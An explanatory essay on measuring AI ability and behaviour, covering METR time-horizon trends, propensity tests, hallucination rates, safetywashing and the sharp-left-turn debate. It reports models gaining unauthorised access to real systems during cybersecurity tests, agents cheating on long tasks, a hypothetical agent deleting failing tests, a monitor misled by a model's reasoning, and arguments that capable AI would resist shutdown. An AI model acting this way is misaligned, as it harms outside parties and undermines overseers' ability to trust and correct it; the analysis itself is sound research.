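In the original 2025 results, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings, in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also removed or repaired tasks that had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy loopholes. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, partly because the new calculation reused the old estimates for models from before 2023, but the more recent pace looked considerably faster.

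| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Growth per year | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The claim that horizons grow about tenfold a year is based on a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months. As the table shows, that figure applies only to models released since 2024 and measured on the original suite. Newsroom America describes METR's chart as showing a doubling every four months, which is close to the version 1.1 figure for models released since 2023. Because doubling times vary with the period and the suite, a quoted figure needs to include both.

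The models did not change between the two versions of METR's task set, but the estimates did. Those for two early GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

The estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. These are from early 2026:

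| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra, and the others come from the January release. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are not exact.

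The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the uncertainty about this one model is as large as a year of progress. The suite had become too easy: of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Testers need many tasks that the model fails, as well as many that it passes, to locate a 50% point.

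The trend is better established than the individual horizons because errors in the horizons tend to affect all models similarly. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor. The whole line would be too high, but its slope would be about right.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, it also encountered cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. To address the shortage of hard tasks, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, alongside the judgement tasks, Newsroom America reports. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

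### How long do the longest tasks take?

People had been timed on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and the times for the rest are estimates. Paying several engineers to work for days on the same problem is expensive, especially if half of them fail. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or the times people took while checking the task for errors.

Some of the eight-hour figures are time budgets rather than measures of how long people took to finish. In RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR records these tasks as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached in about that time.

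Errors in the estimates for long tasks most affect the newest models' horizons. Between March 2023 and February 2026, the horizon grew from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was six hours, there was one fewer doubling, and each took 5.2 months. A twofold error in the latest horizon changes the doubling time by about 15%.

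ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in human completion times more thoroughly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

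ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one potentially important bias. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, who would have finished them faster than typical testers. If so, the measured times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption when they reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve can bend but can't go down, and it is the same for every system.

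The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks on METR's suite are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Therefore, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling outside the flat stretch but by only a tenth of a unit per doubling inside it, and that models improve by one unit every seven months. Their horizon would rise from 2 minutes to 30 in less than three months, then return to doubling every seven months. This would look like a burst of progress, even though the models had improved at a constant rate.

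Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results for each group from the other four. Their two models predicted results better than METR's straight-line approach on all 12 measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error. The largest corrections were for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

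The reanalysis does not overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute. When they plotted each system's underlying ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled values were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how fast ability has grown on its tasks, but its labels in minutes are misleading in the flat stretch.

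The finding matters more for the future, because no one knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours that the suite covers. If difficulty levels off again between a week and a month, a small improvement in the models could make horizons jump across that range. Horizons could also stall while models continue to improve, if difficulty rises steeply there.

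### Objections and METR's replies

Many people object that a 50% success rate is too lenient, because few companies would let an agent change a payment system if half of its repairs failed. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the result would depend heavily on details of the method. A few impossible tasks in the set would make the measurement useless.

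The choice of curve also matters more at high success rates. For the repair agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of just under five minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also tries a curve in which the chance of success shrinks by the same proportion with each extra minute of human time, as it would if the agent had a constant risk of making a fatal mistake. With the same 50% horizon, that curve gives an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, which is about three times as long as the 99% horizon from METR's formula.

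METR also replies that the trend is much the same at higher success rates. In the original work, the horizon doubled every 207 days at 50% success and every 204 days at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concludes that after about two doublings, agents will do at 80% reliability what they now do at 50%. That meant 14 months at the pace of the time. The repair agent in the example needs 2.3 doublings, or a little over eight months if each takes 3.6 months. So a 50% horizon is a reasonable way to track growth, but the owner of a payment system should wait for one at a higher success rate.

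The tasks are also much tidier than real work. METR has rated them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes during the task or resources are limited. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score is 3.2 out of 16, and no task scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is decent evidence that a little mess doesn't slow progress, but the suite has no very messy tasks that could show whether a lot of mess does.

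Evidence from workplaces is less favourable. Naam argues that between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation. But this result concerns the level models have reached, so it is compatible with very fast growth towards that standard.

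METR accepts the complaint that it has too few long tasks. Adding more in January lowered the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but the interval is still wide. The problem will recur as long as horizons grow several times faster than METR can build and time new tasks.

### Growth outside METR's suite

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 16-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another field.

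The measured growth rate can also depend on how people estimate task lengths. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from the same year on their own suite. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates, which assume an engineer who already knows the code, are too low for the easiest problems. That would understate weak models' horizons and so overstate the growth rate.

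In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with questions about videos, where the time people needed had little to do with whether AI succeeded, and a 2026 study of a wide range of economically relevant tasks that found a similarly weak relationship. A horizon would be close to meaningless in such a field, because a system might succeed at half of the tasks at every length. Measuring progress there requires another scale, such as a success rate on a fixed set of jobs or an ability estimate from item response theory.

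### When to extend the line

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave 2027 or even late 2026. The same calculation can start from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a working month. The table shows the resulting dates, including those for both ends of the model's confidence interval.

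| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | October 2028 | February 2028 | October 2026 |
| 109 days | August 2027 | March 2027 | July 2026 |
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |

These dates are more than two years apart, even though they all assume that exponential growth continues. They also apply only to tasks like METR's. Agents have already completed longer tasks on some software projects where the results are easy to check. In mid-2026, METR reported that agents could recreate some complex programs that would take a person weeks, without seeing the original code. It also found that agents had cheated on some of the long tasks they seemed to complete.

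Past forecasts have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described reasonable arguments for expecting horizons of about eight hours by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but nowhere near that fast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to 24 hours, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

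Statistical fit alone can't show how long a trend will last. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its 2025 data much better than a straight line did, but growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. It is more useful to ask whether the causes of growth will persist. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents would speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it. AI may also accelerate its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility.

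Extrapolation is easiest to defend when it covers only one or two doublings, applies to tasks much like those already tested, and gives a range of dates that reflects the uncertainty in the starting point. For example, the owner of an agent that repairs Python code can reasonably plan for next year's version to handle faults that take longer to fix but are of the kind it already repairs. The same trend is weak evidence about when the agent will be able to negotiate with a supplier, and no evidence that 99% of its repairs will be good by a particular date.

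Very long horizons raise another difficulty, because long projects tend to split into shorter ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can easily divide a month of work on an online shop. If most big projects can be divided this easily, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on software projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Their horizon would then have no clear upper limit. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

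## Separating what a system can do from what it tends to do

An agent that can complete longer tasks can also do more damage. Suppose a repair agent fixes faults that would take an engineer two days, but sometimes deletes the tests when they keep failing. Being able to complete longer tasks wouldn't stop it from deleting tests, and might lead its owner to trust it with bigger projects.

A *propensity* is something a system tends to do, as opposed to something it can do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, prefer this word to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. A propensity describes how a system behaves, while alignment is how well that behaviour matches what designers or users intend. A tendency to write long comments in code is a propensity, but it is a failure of alignment only if the designers or users wanted short ones.

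Propensities also need a different kind of test. Testers use elicitation to find an agent's best performance, but to learn what it tends to do, they have to test it in conditions like those in which people will use it and count how often the behaviour occurs. Repairing one very hard fault is decent evidence of an agent's skill if luck is unlikely, but leaving one customer database alone is hardly any evidence that it is careful.

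### Could a very capable system have any goal at all?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine need not be wise or kind, though many people expect it to be. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to very broad capability.

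Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine whatever goal they liked.

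The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths, and that understanding them would motivate it to act well. One reply draws on the philosopher David Hume, who thought beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know that cruelty is wrong and not care.

Bostrom's thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely good at planning without ever forming such beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

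Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still plan very well, and so be intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

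This is a good defence of what is possible, though it succeeds partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A critic can still find it odd that a mind very good at discovering every other kind of truth would miss the moral ones. Bostrom answers that grasping moral truths might take another faculty. That answer is coherent but unproven.

High ability doesn't guarantee good goals, which is reason enough to assess the two separately when judging an AI system. Ability and behaviour could still be correlated, just as tall people tend to be heavier even though any height could in principle go with any weight. How often training produces capable systems with bad goals is an empirical question.

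### Too little and too much

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. In item response theory, more ability always makes success more likely, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong.

In one example, an agent must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. A reckless agent takes the long shot, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. To succeed, the agent needs a level of risk aversion between −3 and 1.

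The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for each end of the band:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

- θ is the strength of the agent's propensity.
- l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band.
- a determines how sharply success falls near the limits. It is larger for narrow bands.
- A rescales the result so that an agent in the exact middle of the band always succeeds.
- σ is the same logistic function as in item response theory.

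If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second curve equals 1 everywhere and the formula becomes the ordinary formula for ability. The table compares the two cases, using a basic slope of 1.

| Agent's level (θ) | Success with limits of −3 and 1 | Success with no upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17% | 27% |
| −3 | 54% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 3 | 4% | 99.8% |

The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose an agent biased towards red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias will make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the agent can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

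Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in twelve language models: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being outgoing, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect a bias more than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question from written rubrics, much as GPT-4o had rated demands for Zhou and colleagues. They then fitted θ to each model's right and wrong answers.

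They also used prompts to push each model towards one extreme or the other, in seven steps. The measured propensity usually shifted with the prompt, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. One exception was a Nemotron model that hardly responded to prompts about being outgoing. Since a prompt can change a propensity this much, a claim about what a model tends to do should specify the prompt, just as a claim about capability should.

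The researchers next tested whether propensities help predict success on other tests. They used 360 questions, each with a passage of text, and half of the passages didn't contain the answer. Like Zhou and colleagues, they trained a program for each model that used ratings of the abilities each question required to predict whether the model would succeed. Adding the band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how they prompted the models. On six existing benchmarks, adding several propensities raised the average AUROC by 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had never seen, but the gain was close to zero on familiar benchmarks.

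An increase of 0.019 means the program correctly ranks about two more pairs of questions in every hundred. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues report that capability and propensity together predict better than either does separately, but their main results compare the combination only with capability alone. They expect propensities to matter more for agents on long or social tasks, which they haven't yet tested.

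The formula also measures a propensity by its effect on success, which is not always what people care about. If deleting a failing test makes an agent's repair pass, the habit raises the agent's score. A safety tester would have to count the deletions separately.

Romero and colleagues have since released questions for 28 propensities, including altruism, competitiveness and the need for power. To check the questions, they asked GPT-5.1 to estimate each band without seeing the intended one. Its estimates matched both ends of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. That is a fairly rough match, because each question is meant to separate two neighbouring levels. The check concerned only the questions, so it is not evidence of how any AI system behaves.

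### How often models guess

The most familiar propensity of chatbots is guessing. When a model doesn't know an answer, it can say so or make one up, and two models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how they respond. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of both knowledge and guessing, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. Their company, Artificial Analysis, now runs a harder version.

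Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering only partly. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, with 79%, and net score, with 67. The 12-point difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers were roughly 57% of the questions it didn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon was less accurate but far more cautious, with a rate of only 4%.

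Which of these a user should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A cautious model might know 60% of the answers and have a hallucination rate of 4%, so it would get 1.6% of all questions wrong (4% of the 40% it doesn't know). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 has the higher net score, 67 to about 58. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, as it might in a hospital, the cautious model is ahead by 52 to 19.

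A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, but it would be useless. As with risk aversion, the best level of caution lies between the extremes.

Comparing two models can show whether a developer has changed a model's knowledge or its behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong. It probably wasn't declining questions at random, because that would also have removed many correct answers. If accuracy had started at 50%, for example, random refusals on that scale would have cut it to about 36%,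 unless the new model also had much more knowledge.

The hallucination rate doesn't measure only propensity, because recognising a gap in one's knowledge is itself an ability. It also doesn't separate guesses from honest mistakes, such as when somebody firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Overall scores often mix what a system can do with what it tends to do. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the company's "Intelligence Index" to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Lowering a model's hallucination rate from 92% to 51% would add about two points to its index even if the model had learned no new facts.

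### Skill without good judgement

Poor judgement matters more as agents gain skill. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found that the models tended to misread or disregard evidence that the systems were real, and that they would take harmful actions to finish the task. They didn't pursue any goal beyond the exercise or try to hide what they had done. A less skilled model with the same tendencies would have done less harm because it couldn't have got into the systems.

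Anthropic investigated by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents and editing the evidence they saw. If a model is taking real-world harm into account, evidence of such harm should change what it does. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it somewhat clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised its actions.

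The assessment also suggests that ability doesn't determine behaviour. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These percentages may not apply to real situations, because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

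Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect behaviour this serious. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Testers can measure a system's hacking skill without anticipating that combination, but they may miss a propensity that appears only in situations they didn't think to create.

### Safety research and capabilities research

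Incidents like these help explain why some researchers avoid work that makes AI systems more capable. If a system's skill grows faster than its judgement, the same recklessness can do more damage, and people have less time to fix it. Others argue that other companies will do the work anyway, and researchers need advanced models to study the problems those models have.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers researchers a checklist for judging whether a project improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. It uses the term "capabilities externalities" for a project's side effects on general capabilities. For example, if a method for checking an agent's plans for danger also makes the agent much better at planning, that improvement is a capabilities externality.

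One item on the checklist is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill under study in people. If so, improving that skill probably makes a model better at many things. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a large externality as some evidence, though not decisive, against a project's value for safety. They also see no need to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, because rapid progress has already given safety researchers plenty to work on.

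The balance between safety and usefulness matters because people use better systems more. Suppose an agent has a serious accident in one repair out of 300, and a new technique reduces that to one in 600. If the technique also makes the agent so useful that its owner gives it four times as many repairs, the number of accidents doubles.

### Safetywashing

A company can present a more capable model as a safer one if the safety benchmarks it uses mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often this could happen in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used principal component analysis to combine twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

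| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safety training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text-based games | −0.50 |
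| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like ordinary capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with general ability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

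More capable models were better at recognising what is wrong in ETHICS but did not behave better in the MACHIAVELLI games, which fits the distinction between ability and propensity. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds, since scores on a test of behaviour can also turn out to track ability.

Results can also depend on how a tester scores the same answers. Suppose one model reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another reports 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, only because the first is more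 accurate.

Another measure, root mean square calibration error, compares a model's confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence. Both models get a perfect score of zero on it. Across the language models in the study, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier measure but only 0.20 with the calibration error.

These correlations come from models ranging from half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to more than a hundred billion, and such a wide range strengthens the correlation between almost any two tests. The companies with the largest models may also have done the most safety training, in which case ability was not the only cause of the higher scores. A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with ability. Repeating fewer falsehoods is good for users however a model achieves it, but a developer can't call it a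 special safety achievement if any larger model would do the same.

Some later tests better separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so knowing more doesn't automatically lower it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept their questions easy for a similar reason. Later evidence suggests that more capable models don't inevitably behave worse. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally decreased over time across its production models, though Mythos 5 was an outlier.

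### The dispute over human feedback

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* points to research that advances both safety and capabilities, and rejects the idea that the two are always separate or in conflict. Monitoring is a good example of safety work that needs capability. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Better judgement would make a monitor safer, and would probably also make it better at other jobs.

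Training on human feedback is the most disputed case. Its defenders say it makes a model easier to direct, which is different from making it more skilful. As Harding and Sharadin argued, it seems to mostly change what a model attempts. Critics reply that people prefer competent answers, so rewarding preferred answers also rewards competence. On this view, "aligning" a coding assistant with its users largely means making it better at coding.

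Ren and colleagues' results partly support the critics. Models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 0.62 with general ability. Some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. But a correlation between benchmark scores and ability doesn't show that feedback training works by raising ability. A company could test this by comparing a model that had feedback training with a copy that didn't, under the best conditions for each.

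People who disagree about whether feedback training increases capabilities can both be right, because they may be talking about different things. If a model knows how to repair a website but often ignores the user's request, feedback training may add no new skill to the network and still make the product far more capable. That product will attract customers and money for larger models. Someone worried about what a thief could do with the network should look at its underlying abilities, while someone worried about the pace of the industry should also count the commercial effect.

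A label such as "safety research" is a poor guide to a project's effects. It is better to estimate how much the project improves safety and how much it improves everything else. A monitor that improves safety modestly and is useless for other work may be worth more than a project that improves safety further but also speeds up every coding agent.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

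In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicted that an AI system would one day begin to work very well in areas far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that the good behaviour it had learned would not carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these helped them pass on their genes. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their only goal, and they even invented condoms. Their abilities still worked in a new world of machines and cities, but they kept pursuing the old rewards, such as food and sex.

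Soares also gives a reason to expect this in AI. A system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from many different tasks, so training pulls it more strongly towards general competence than towards any particular goal. A capable system with some other goal would also have reasons to resist restrictions, since it could achieve almost nothing once shut down. Bostrom made a similar point about self-preservation.

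*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay from Goodfire AI, argues that a capable model may correct its factual mistakes but keep its undesirable tendencies. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers involving logarithms usually start with the digit 2. If it uses this rule to model a bridge, the results will be inconsistent or the program will fail, and a clever model can trace the error and correct it. Suppose instead that a model has learned to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. This doesn't cause any calculation to fail. The model may notice the desire, but it will decide whether to change it based on what it already wants.

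This argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on comparing engineers with evolution, but people can supply some of the missing correction by watching what a model does and training it again. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, lists opposing essays by Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge. Pope argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. Optimists argue that a model robustly motivated to be helpful could apply that motivation in many kinds of situations, while pessimists doubt that training produces such a robust motivation. The review traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

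OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on the dispute. Researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They gave the first 230,000 invented documents about AIs choosing to behave well, the second documents about AIs choosing to behave badly, and the third neither. All three copies then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

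The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions much like the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests. The average scores of all three copies did not differ significantly on tasks where they acted as agents. Good behaviour learned from the documents generalised little, as Soares would expect.

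But the training in mathematics and coding improved behaviour on all but one of the conversation tests, whereas Soares expects growing competence to break alignment. Neither result settles whether he is right, because reading stories about well-behaved AIs is a weak form of alignment training and the model was far too limited to make the leap he describes. OpenAI also did not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

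The Anthropic incidents are mixed evidence too. The models' hacking skill carried over to the real internet, but their caution about harming real companies often did not. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning even on a test the models had not trained on, so some good behaviour generalised. The models also kept working on the exercises people had set instead of adopting their own goals. Skill may already carry over to unfamiliar situations more reliably than restraint, but that is a much weaker claim than saying alignment will collapse suddenly and predictably.

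Soares says that a model answering moral questions well wouldn't reassure him, because knowing the right answer doesn't make a system act on it. He might change his mind if scientists understood intelligence better, or if systems passed certain levels of ability, which he doesn't specify, without a sharp left turn. He admits that sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late, which makes the strong version of his claim very hard to test in advance.

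The weaker version is easier to test, but "further" needs a definition. Suppose a developer trains a repair agent on Python projects to ask before deleting data, then moves it to hospital databases. Its success rate falls from 90% to 72%, and it asks permission before 79% of deletions, down from 99%. Whether its skill generalised further than its restraint depends on the measure. Both rates fell by about a fifth, which suggests the two generalised equally well, but failed repairs became about three times as common while deletions without permission became 21 times as common. The hospital may not be able to recover the deleted records.

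## Using capability findings in safety decisions

The hospital needs to know whether an agent deletes records without asking before it gives the agent any records. Developers of advanced AI have the same problem on a larger scale. Many of them handle it by testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. The case for this approach has three premises:

1. To cause serious harm, an AI system needs the ability to do it, something that turns the ability to harmful ends (its own propensities or a malicious user), and an opportunity.
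2. Developers can test for the ability before they release the system.
3. Abilities grow faster than people can build safeguards.

If all three are true, tests of ability warn developers while they still have time to act.

The first premise is close to common sense, and it's useful because removing any one of the three prevents the harm. But some serious harms require hardly any ability. Almost any agent with a command line can delete a database, so the hospital learns little by testing whether its agent can, and should look at the agent's permissions and habits instead. Tracking capability helps most with harms that are difficult to cause, such as making a biological weapon. Ability can also create opportunity, because an agent that is good enough at hacking may get permissions the hospital withheld.

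The second premise is only partly true. A test can give much stronger evidence that a system has an ability than that it lacks one. Testing before release may also be too late, since a company's own staff use and test its models before customers do. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign of growing risk. The incident arose from a model evaluation.

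The third premise is the hardest to test because abilities and safeguards can't be measured in the same unit. A company can withdraw an agent's access in an afternoon, but protecting a model from theft by a foreign government may take years. Developers can also slow development. But it is enough to show that some abilities arrive so quickly that work on their safeguards must begin beforehand. OpenAI's experience supports this weaker premise. On July 9, 2026, it judged its newest models to be below the highest danger level in cybersecurity. On September 1, less than eight weeks later, it announced that another model had reached that level.

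### Why acting matters more than exam knowledge

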